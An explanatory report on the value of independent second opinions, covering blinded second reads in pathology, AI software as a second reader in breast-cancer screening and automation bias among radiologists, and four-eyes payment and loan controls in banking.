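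This suggests that blinding matters more when a general pathologist refers a slide to a specialist. In the skin simulation, general pathologists were wrong on 52.8 percent of slides and specialists on 40.5 percent. In every 100 slides, those that only the specialist would get right must therefore outnumber those that only the general pathologist would get right by about 12. If the specialist adopted the general pathologist's diagnosis on a third of the slides that only one of them would get right, the specialist's accuracy would fall by about four percentage points. The study by Kerr and colleagues included only specialists, so it could not detect this effect. By the same arithmetic, showing the first diagnosis should help when a beginner reads after an expert.

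The unblinded groups of three did as well as the blinded ones, which is puzzling. Copying should make a group less accurate even when it leaves each member's accuracy unchanged, because a vote works best when its members make different mistakes. If everyone copied the first specialist, the group would be right only 65.3 percent of the time.

The later specialists may have accepted correct diagnoses more readily than wrong ones. Specialists were not randomly assigned to blinded or unblinded reading, so the later group may also have been better pathologists. Of the later group, 63 percent had at least ten years' experience with such growths, compared with 45 percent of the original group. There could also be a real difference in accuracy that the comparison missed by chance, because a rough 95 percent confidence interval for unblinded reading runs from about 3 points worse to 4 points better.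 The evidence that earlier diagnoses sway specialists is therefore stronger than the evidence that this doesn't reduce their accuracy.

### How much agreement is worth

The groups differed more in how often their members agreed. All three specialists chose the same class in 59.8 percent of unblinded groups and 49.9 percent of blinded ones. When the final diagnosis was wrong, the figures were 29.9 and 19.0 percent.

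The next table combines these percentages with the accuracy figures to show what would happen to 1,000 slides as difficult as those in the study.

| Per 1,000 slides | Blinded | Unblinded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree and are right | 440 | 508 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 59 | 90 |
| They disagree, and the final diagnosis is right | 252 | 191 |
| They disagree, and the final diagnosis is wrong | 249 | 211 |

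Three matching opinions are still good evidence when the specialists can see each other's diagnoses. About 15 percent of the unanimous diagnoses are wrong, compared with 12 percent when the specialists are blinded, which is a fairly small loss of reliability for any one patient.

But a laboratory can also treat disagreement as a warning, and send disputed slides to another expert or order extra tests. When the specialists are blinded, 81 percent of the wrong diagnoses draw at least one dissenting opinion, compared with 70 percent when they are unblinded. With blinding, the laboratory would have 501 disputed slides instead of 402, including 38 more of the wrong diagnoses. The extra warnings don't help if the laboratory just reports the majority diagnosis.

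The third specialists were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier diagnoses, rating their confidence 0.56 points higher on a six-point scale than when there was any disagreement. That gap is sizeable, since about 90 percent of all ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Some of it is probably justified, because specialists agree more often on easy slides and should feel more confident about them. But a specialist who has been swayed by two earlier opinions may then take those opinions as confirmation of their own view.

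Seven of the 16 unblinded groups gave one of the thicker invasive melanomas a final diagnosis of class III or lower. In two of those seven, all three specialists agreed on class III, which covers severely abnormal moles and melanoma in situ. The suggested treatment for class III is to remove less than a centimetre of surrounding skin. A thicker invasive melanoma calls for removing at least a centimetre, and doctors should also consider further tests or drug treatment. A patient told that three specialists agreed would have little reason to ask for a fourth opinion.

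Most errors in the study were less serious than this. Kerr and colleagues point out that calling a moderately abnormal mole harmless is unlikely to affect the patient. They also accept that some of the "errors" may only reflect uncertain diagnostic criteria.

### Read blind first, then discuss

Kerr and colleagues propose that the second pathologist make a diagnosis without seeing the first one, and that the two pathologists discuss the case openly if their diagnoses differ. Elmore similarly told MDedge that second pathologists should work without the first report "at least initially".

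Recording their own diagnosis before opening the first report would be a modest change for many specialists. Of the 151 who gave unblinded opinions, 77 percent said they normally look at the slides before reading the first diagnosis, but read it before finalising their own. About half of the pathologists in the breast study said they already hide their diagnosis when they ask a colleague for an opinion.

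Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, objected in the same MDedge article that the first report may contain critical information, and that pathologists should decide case by case whether to read it. A slide alone may indeed not be enough. In the five cases that the melanoma unit changed from benign to melanoma, magnified examination of the skin had already suggested an abnormal growth. But a laboratory can pass on such findings, along with the patient's age and history, and withhold only the first pathologist's diagnosis. The trial tested the effect of knowing that diagnosis, so its results are no reason to withhold the other information.

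The number of discussions should be manageable in breast pathology. If two pathologists each agree with the expert panel on 92.2 percent of ordinary biopsies, they can disagree with each other on at most 15.6 percent. Skin slides would need more time, because any two pathologists disagreed on about 45 percent of them in the skin simulation. However, an ordinary caseload would include many more easy slides.

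The weakest part of the case for the proposal is that none of these studies tested the discussion itself. The less experienced pathologist may give way even when they are right. In the small Dutch test of chest radiographs, pairs who read together did little better than single readers. Recording both diagnoses before the discussion would at least keep a record of any disagreement, and the laboratory could later check whether its discussions tend to end with the correct diagnosis. If the two pathologists still disagree, the skin results support asking a specialist to decide.

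Discussion also can't help if both pathologists independently make the same mistake. Blinded groups of three were unanimously wrong on about 59 slides in 1,000, and two pathologists will agree on a wrong diagnosis more often than three will. According to Kerr and colleagues, only long-term follow-up for spread or death, or possibly detailed genetic testing, could settle the diagnosis of the most ambiguous growths.

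## Can AI take the place of the second human reader?

Software can probably replace the second radiologist without making breast screening less accurate, and it roughly halves the reading that people have to do. It also flags many cancers that two radiologists would miss. But when researchers in England tested the whole process, including arbitration, the arbitrators dismissed most of those extra cancers. In many cases the software had marked the wrong part of the breast, so the arbitrators had little reason to agree with it.

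### Four ways to use the software

Screening programmes can use AI in at least four ways, and evidence for one of them says little about the others:

- The software replaces the second reader. A radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the software's result, and people settle any disagreement.
- The software acts as a third reader, in addition to two radiologists.
- The software sorts the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist reads most of them and two read the rest.
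- The software marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist sees the marks while reading.

Software that replaces a reader, or acts as a third one, gives the programme an independent opinion, much as a blinded human reader does. If radiologists see the software's marks before they decide, their opinion is no longer independent of the software's.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations. Replacing a reader with software made little difference to the number of cancers found (ratio 0.98, 95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05) and had no clear effect on recalls. Using software to sort examinations by risk also made little difference to the number of cancers found, and led to 11 percent fewer recalls.

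Most of these studies were simulations with old mammograms. When the software disagreed with the first reader, researchers often reused the original arbitrators' decision, or the second reader's verdict if the case had not gone to arbitration. But none of those people had seen the software's warning, so their decisions are a poor guide to how they would have responded to it. Studies in which people work with the software are more informative.

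### Sorting by risk in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi, Roy and Molière, one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks for scores of 8 or higher. They were to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless they found an obvious false alarm. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interim analysis in which this procedure reduced screen reading by 44 percent.

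| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers, and they did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Chance could explain the difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

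The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Although screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, only 0.2 fewer women per 1,000 developed an interval cancer, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. These cancers raise the measured sensitivity whether they were caught early or overdiagnosed.

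MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can safely do much less double reading if software chooses the cases. It doesn't show what an independent second reader adds, because the radiologists saw the software's output for the riskier examinations. When two radiologists read a case, both saw the software's marks and could make the same mistake. The Dutch radiologists who saw a technologist's warning had the same problem.

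### A warning after the radiologist has decided

In the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Each woman still had two human readers, who could choose for every examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The software showed its strongest warnings only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

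The viewer labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to the recall of 541 women, of whom 204 (38 percent) had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all recalled women in the AI group. The other radiologist may also have flagged some of these 204 cancers, so they were not necessarily all extra finds. The 1,156 rejected alerts may include some missed cancers, which only later follow-up would reveal.

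Eisemann and colleagues estimate that readings with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and readings without it found 5.7, with about the same number of recalls. Women were not randomly assigned, and radiologists used the AI viewer more often for examinations that the software had labelled normal, so the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between readers. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. The adjustment was necessary, but it makes the favourable result dependent on a statistical model. About 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, and chance could explain the increase in invasive cancers.

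Seeing the "normal" label before reading the images could also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this label. In the other group, where the software produced the label but nobody saw it, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The shortfall looks worrying, but the numbers are small, and radiologists recalled women with a "normal" label slightly more often when they could see it, so the label did not simply discourage recalls.

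### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this bias in mammography by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

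Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion attributed to AI was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. These figures don't estimate error rates in real screening, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a screening programme would probably accept.

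Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real software and tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

For the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This suggests that the lack of a warning made them search less thoroughly, although the change was small.

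With AI, the readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, and their specificity for these cases rose from 21 to 39 percent. They may have learned to distrust the marks. They may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session, which would explain both the missed cancers and the drop in unnecessary recalls. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the order.

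*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern in a larger test, in which radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, they flagged 23 fewer cancers (sensitivity fell from 84 to 78 percent) and 69 fewer healthy women (specificity rose from 67 to 85 percent). The software alone flagged even fewer examinations, so the radiologists had moved towards its verdicts.

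In these tests, the lack of a warning seems to have influenced readers strongly. In ordinary double reading in England, by contrast, second readers did not seem to copy the first reader's passes, perhaps because they expected a pass anyway. But if half the women in a test have cancer, a pass from accurate software is evidence, so a sensible reader will give it some weight. The tests may therefore exaggerate how many cancers readers would miss in everyday screening.

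People's trust in a first reading also varies with the setting. Sossavi and colleagues showed second readers the first reader's marks, which came at random from either a radiologist or software. The odds that second readers would correct a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from software, mostly because they rejected its false alarms. Telling them who or what had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. But the final verdicts were less accurate when software read first (80.8 percent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 percent), because the software had marked so many healthy women.

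### Software as a separate reader

To avoid automation bias in the first reading, a programme can hide the software's output until the radiologist has finished. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that did this with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the software each read every examination without access to the other results. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists then discussed it and could see the software's marks and scores.

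The first radiologist and the software together found 261 cancers, 11 more than the 250 found by the two radiologists. The software found 19 that both radiologists had missed, and the second radiologist found eight that the first radiologist and the software had missed. Replacing the second radiologist with the software also led to 21 percent more women being flagged, but 4 percent fewer were recalled after the discussions.

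A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), included 15,356 women. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software found ten more.

Subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers shows what happened to women whom only the software had flagged.

| | Stockholm, flagged by a radiologist | Stockholm, flagged only by software | Germany, flagged by a radiologist | Germany, flagged only by software |
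| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women discussed | 4,104 | 1,898 | 1,403 | 861 |
| Recalled | 1,629 (40%) | 87 (5%) | 689 (49%) | 149 (17%) |
| Had cancer | 250 | 19 | 105 | 10 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 15% | 22% | 15% | 7% |

Both teams were much less willing to recall a woman if only the software had flagged her. This was partly sensible, because two radiologists had already cleared her and the software flagged many healthy women. But Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had cleared a woman made the Stockholm radiologists more likely to dismiss correct warnings. The table is consistent with this, since the few women they did recall were more likely than usual to have cancer. The radiologists may have acted only on the most convincing warnings and dismissed other cancers. If the software had replaced a radiologist, only one colleague would have cleared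 the woman, and this effect might have been weaker.

The German radiologists recalled a larger share of the women flagged only by the software than the radiologists in the other study did, but a smaller share of those recalls were correct. In both studies, the screening programme found cancer in about 1 percent of the women flagged only by the software. The software and its settings differed, and there were only 29 such cancers across the two studies, so the comparison can't show which team better balanced finding cancers against avoiding unnecessary recalls.

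*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes another way to handle these cases. After ordinary double reading, staff reviewed the cases that only the software had flagged. They recalled 70 more women and found 24 more cancers, so about a third of the extra recalls were correct.

Using AI as a third reader mainly helps find more cancers, but using it to replace a radiologist also means missing some. In the German study, the software missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a slower-growing type. If the software had replaced a radiologist, the programme would have gained the ten cancers that only the software found but lost four or five others. Lehnen and colleagues therefore want to keep both human readers, although 13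 cancers are too few to show that the software is generally worse at finding aggressive tumours.

### What arbitrators did with the extra cancers

Neither study reported how many of the women the radiologists dismissed later developed cancer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could find out because they used old mammograms from women whose outcomes they already knew. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up.

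The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In the human arm, they used the original verdicts of both readers. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with one from Google's software. They then asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall.

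The arbitrators first looked at the mammograms, including earlier ones where available. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the software's marks. So they knew when the second opinion came from software, as they would in practice.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
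| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| Healthy women flagged | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards, the difference was only nine, which chance could explain. Final sensitivity was 49.2 percent for the AI arm and 48.0 percent for the human arm. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers found at the next screen, three years later.

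These results still support replacing the second reader with AI. The researchers set out to show that sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points lower in the AI arm, and both were at least as high. But the results give little evidence that AI will lead to earlier diagnosis.

Arbitrations rose by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and 22 percent at the one that already arbitrated every recall. Two people still had to read the 8.7 percent of examinations that the software could not process, such as those of women with implants.

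Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40 percent if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but the saving calculated from their counts on that assumption seems nearer to a third. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same software, used the same assumption and estimated a saving of 32 percent. Either saving would be considerable for a service short of radiologists.

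### The 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Arbitrators overruled the software in 93 cases where it had flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it. To find out whether the arbitrators had ignored good advice, the researchers compared the software's marks with the true position of the tumour, which they knew for 84 of the women.

| Software's marks | Women |
| --- | --- |
| Marked the cancer and nothing else | 24 |
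| Marked the cancer, but also other areas | 20 |
| Marked one of the woman's cancers and missed another | 4 |
| Did not mark the cancer correctly | 36 |

In 36 of the 84 cases, then, the software correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined the marked area and saw healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the warning. Recalling the woman might not have helped her, because the follow-up tests would probably have concentrated on that area.

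The arbitrators clearly rejected good advice in only 24 cases, and some of those rejections may have been reasonable at the time. Of the 93 women, 52 had a cancer found only at the next screen and 28 had an interval cancer, so most of the tumours were probably faint. A recall three years early might have ended with normal test results.

Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbitrators. About 75 percent of the 93 cases had them, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. An area that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless, and the arbitrators knew the software did not use earlier images.

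The arbitrators' mistakes also have to be weighed against the false alarms they stopped. The software flagged 3,124 healthy women, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

The wrong marks make the software's results before arbitration look better than they were. On its own, it flagged 27 percent of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the tumour in only 16 percent. It also flagged 7 percent of healthy women, and flagging 7 percent of all women at random would pick up 7 percent of future cancers. Kelly and colleagues, who tested the software on 115,973 women, likewise report that it flagged 25 percent of interval cancers but located only 58 percent of those precisely. Human readers may also have flagged some cancers by chance, but the researchers could not check this from the old records.

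### When different errors are useful

A low error correlation is not enough when arbitrators decide, because they also have to recognise which of the second reader's findings are correct.

Let *a* be the number of cancers that only the software would flag, and *h* the number that only the second radiologist would flag. If arbitrators keep a share *k*ₐ of the software's cancers and a share *k*ₕ of the radiologist's, replacing the radiologist changes the number of cancers found by approximately

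*k*ₐ*a* − *k*ₕ*h*.

In the data from Kelly and colleagues, *a* was 231 and *h* was 40. Suppose arbitrators keep 24 of the radiologist's 40 cancers (60 percent). If they also keep 60 percent of the software's 231, the programme detects about 115 more cancers. If they keep only 10 percent, it detects no more than before. The study's estimate of a 17.7 percent increase in detection with software was based on cancers counted before arbitration, so it did not allow for this loss.

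Arbitrators probably find it harder to recognise the software's correct findings than a colleague's. They are radiologists or radiographers, and may not see a tumour that is too faint for two other human readers, even with a box drawn around it. In London, arbitrators kept the flag on 41 percent of the later cancers flagged in the human arm, but on only 25 percent of those flagged in the AI arm.

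Google's software showed arbitrators only boxes, without the reason a human reader would have to give. It also gave no score, so arbitrators could not tell a strong warning from one that had barely passed the threshold. Most had never used AI before, and when asked how far they trusted the software, 15 of 21 chose "somewhat", the second-lowest answer.

Warren and colleagues suggest that the software show readers its confidence in each mark and the kind of abnormality it has found, and that it compare the images with earlier mammograms. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which warnings proved right. Another option is to recall women with very high scores without arbitration. MASAI's rule for the top 1 percent came close to this, since a radiologist needed a clear reason to dismiss the warning.

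Fewer false alarms would help too, because correct warnings are easy to overlook among thousands of wrong ones. Keeping false alarms down takes continuous work. When Kelly and colleagues ran the software alongside normal screening at two London services, without letting it affect patients, it initially flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The researchers had set the software's threshold using mammograms from 2016, and the newer images differed. After they raised the threshold, the software flagged 6.7 and 10 percent.

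*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger study, now beginning, that will test whether software can replace the second reader. It will include 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the start of recruitment for what appears to be the same trial, called EDITH, but warned that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. If the researchers follow the women whom arbitrators clear against the software's advice, they can find out whether arbitrators get better with experience at recognising its correct warnings.

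## Do four-eyes controls in finance prevent errors and fraud?

Four-eyes controls can prevent bad decisions in finance, but the evidence is much better for loans than for payments or fraud. At one large European bank, requiring a second approval for risky mortgages more than halved defaults. Payment checks have failed badly when everyone involved misunderstood the same software, and no public record shows how many mistakes they catch. In laboratory bribery games, two officials who decided together were more corrupt than one official deciding alone.

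### What the second employee is for

In a typical payment control, one employee (the maker) enters the payment and a second (the checker) compares it with the instruction. Some banks add a third person, the approver. No one can send the payment alone, and any of them can stop it.

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) quotes the international standard that the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators, published in 1997. When a bank applies for a licence, the authorities should check that it will follow the four-eyes principle, which the committee describes as "segregation of various functions, crosschecking, dual control of assets, double signatures" and so on. Double signatures put two people on the same decision, whereas segregation of functions can mean that one person enters a payment and another balances the accounts. The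 wording does not require the second person to reach a verdict before seeing the first person's.

Four-eyes controls are meant to catch mistakes and prevent fraud. The checker can catch a mistake only by noticing something the maker overlooked, but the need for an accomplice may be enough to prevent fraud. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) describe a dishonest bank cashier who cannot approve a fraudulent payment alone and has to find a colleague willing to help. Asking the wrong colleague could end the cashier's career. A control can therefore work well for one purpose and badly for the other. For example, two old friends who know the system thoroughly may be excellent at spotting each other's typing errors but do nothing to prevent theft.

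The checker normally sees what the maker entered, so this is unblinded second reading. In a blinded version, the checker would enter the amount from the original instruction without seeing the maker's entry, and software would compare the two. That would take longer, but the checker could not simply accept the maker's number, as skin pathologists sometimes accepted a diagnosis they were shown.

### Three people with the same misunderstanding

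In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of principal that was not yet due.

Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment of August 11, 2020. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver reviewed it a final time. According to the trial opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, all three wrongly believed that changing one field in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank, when they had to change three to direct it to an internal account.

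A checker who held this belief would see the one changed field and find nothing wrong. Blinding would not have helped, because a checker who filled in a fresh screen without seeing the maker's would probably have changed the same field, and the two entries would have matched.

An invented example shows why a third person adds so little. Suppose that 1,000 payments contain an error. In 900 of them the maker has mistyped or misread something, and any checker has a 90 percent chance of noticing. The other 100 come from a misunderstanding that the whole department shares, so no checker notices. One checker leaves 190 errors, and adding a second leaves 109. If the two checkers' misses were independent, only 36 would remain. Faint tumours cause the same correlation between readers' errors in breast screening, but a bank can reduce it by retraining its staff or replacing a confusing payment screen.

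Choate (2022), another law firm, reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million. The payments matched to the penny what Revlon owed, and in February 2021 the trial court let those lenders keep the money. In September 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), reasoning in part that the lenders should have suspected a mistake. Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because so many people thought the company was insolvent, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

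### The $81 trillion entry

Citibank's parent company made a far larger mistake in April 2024, but this time an employee caught it. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, report that a sanctions filter had stopped four payments totaling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't, so the entry came to $81 trillion.

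A second employee checked the entry and missed the error. The payment went through at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry within hours.

The third employee probably caught the error because they were looking at different evidence. The checker saw the same screen as the maker, with the same long row of digits. The third employee saw the balances, where a sum more than 500 times Citigroup's market value is hard to overlook. Yerushalmy's tuberculosis films had a similar limitation. If every reader of a film missed a lesion, only another kind of evidence could reveal it.

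Blinded entry might also have caught this mistake, but only if the second employee had remembered to delete the zeros.

A check made after a payment helps only while the bank can still undo it. The $81 trillion had moved between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, whereas the Revlon money had already reached the lenders. Citigroup told Fortune that it could not have paid out such a sum and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). If so, the checker's failure was embarrassing but not very dangerous.

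Nobody outside the banks can say how typical these cases are. Gandel and Franklin saw an internal report that listed ten near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 in 2023, but banks do not have to report near misses to regulators. Dickinson Law counted five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014. These counts include only failures, because when a checker spots a wrong amount, the maker corrects it and no journalist hears about it. A screening programme that recorded its interval cancers but not the cancers its readers found would have the same gap in its evidence.

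### Two officials and a bribe

Fraud is even harder to count than error, because successful fraud stays hidden. Economists have therefore tested the four-eyes principle in laboratory games.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, a client could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept a third of the tripled sum, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted kept all of it and then decided whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units but cost the official four and the public 24. The public's earnings went to a group of other participants or, in some sessions, to Doctors without Borders.

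A purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing in return. A corrupt deal therefore needs some trust, or at least an official who hopes for more bribes in later rounds.

In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed again, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed after that, the honest choice took effect.

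Schikora found that a veto like this increased corruption, although it ought to reduce it. If each official would accept a corrupt deal 25 percent of the time, both would accept it at most 25 percent of the time, and only about 6 percent if they decided independently.

| | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 3.6 units |
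| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% | 4.2 units |

Sharing the bribe made corruption slightly less attractive, but not by nearly enough to cancel the effect of deciding in pairs.

The officials' first choices help explain the result. When each received the full bribe, both initially favoured the corrupt deal in 24 percent of cases, about the same as the rate for single officials. They initially disagreed in another 32 percent, and 73 percent of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, although the honest official could have blocked it by continuing to refuse. When the officials shared the bribe, they initially disagreed in 39 percent of cases, and 53 percent of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal.

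If the first choices had been final, corruption under the veto would have been about as common as with one official. This is a good reason to record separate verdicts before people talk, but it would still be a disappointing result for a control meant to reduce corruption.

Persuasion within a round is probably not the whole explanation. In their individual first choices, about 40 percent of the officials in pairs favoured the corrupt deal, compared with 25 percent of those who decided alone. The officials in pairs may have learned from earlier rounds that the deal paid, or felt less responsible because someone else also had to agree.

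Schikora attributes this to two people being better than one at working out how to make money. The pairs tended to refuse small bribes and reward large ones, which gave clients a reason to offer more. In a statistical model of the results, a bribe of two units succeeded 15 percent of the time with a single official and 9 percent with a pair who each received the full amount. For eight units, the figures were 56 and 72 percent. The messages fit this explanation. Of 132 statements, 56 percent were about how to get the most from the client, and only 12 percent mentioned the harm to others.

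Frank and colleagues (2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, in both China and Germany, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to Munich. But *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a second person on the briber's side, as if two managers had to approve a bribe before their company paid it. The second person made no difference when people played once, and led to fewer bribes when they played repeatedly. Repeated play evidently doesn't always help two people collude, and the effect of adding a second person may depend on which side of the deal they are on.

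### What the games leave out

In Schikora's game, the client's bribe went to both officials automatically, and each knew that the other had received it, so a dishonest official did not have to look for an accomplice. A bank employee who wants to steal must first reveal the plan to a colleague who has gained nothing so far and may report it. The officials in the game could not report anyone and faced no risk of punishment, only a fixed cost of four units. The game therefore leaves out the main reason to expect a second approval to deter fraud.

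The officials in each pair also decided jointly, with time set aside for discussion. A payment checker usually acts after the maker, on a separate screen, and need not discuss the payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a committee that awards contracts or permits than about a payments department. It was also small, with 28 pairs of officials and average earnings of about €14.

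Real workplaces may make collusion easier in other ways, though. Colleagues can work together for years, and strict checking can make a person less liked. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave participants a task in which they could report their results honestly or cheat for money, and assigned each of them a leader who could check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second experiment, this benefit did not arise when the cheating was at the leader's own expense. In a bank, the employer bears the loss, so a checker who approves payments without scrutiny might well become popular.

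One precaution is to change the pairs often, so that no two people work together long enough to start colluding. Another is to give the two people different interests, as many banks already do when they lend money.

### A second approval for risky mortgages

Loan approvals are easier to study than payments, because a bank records who approved each loan and later learns whether the borrower repaid it. The best evidence comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which uses about 75,000 mortgage applications to a major European bank between 2008 and 2011.

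At this bank, loan officers met customers and entered their details, and they earned more by making more loans. Software then gave each application a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the loan size with the home's value. Loan officers could approve safe applications alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who received a fixed salary and never met the customer. Risk managers saw the same documents as the loan officer, so they were unblinded. In one example from the 2014 version of Berg's study, a risk manager rejected an application because the house was old and clearly needed work that nobody had included in the costs.

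The bank sent its riskiest loan applications to risk managers for a second approval. Those loans defaulted slightly more often than the others, 3.2 percent compared with 2.8 percent. Because they were riskier to begin with, the difference is little evidence of whether the second approval helped.

Berg used a change in the rules. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the value of the home needed a second approval. From May 2009, some smaller loans to customers with poor ratings needed it too. The table shows the share of borrowers with loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the home's value who defaulted within two years.

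| Credit rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Second approval from May 2009? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or 4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | No |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

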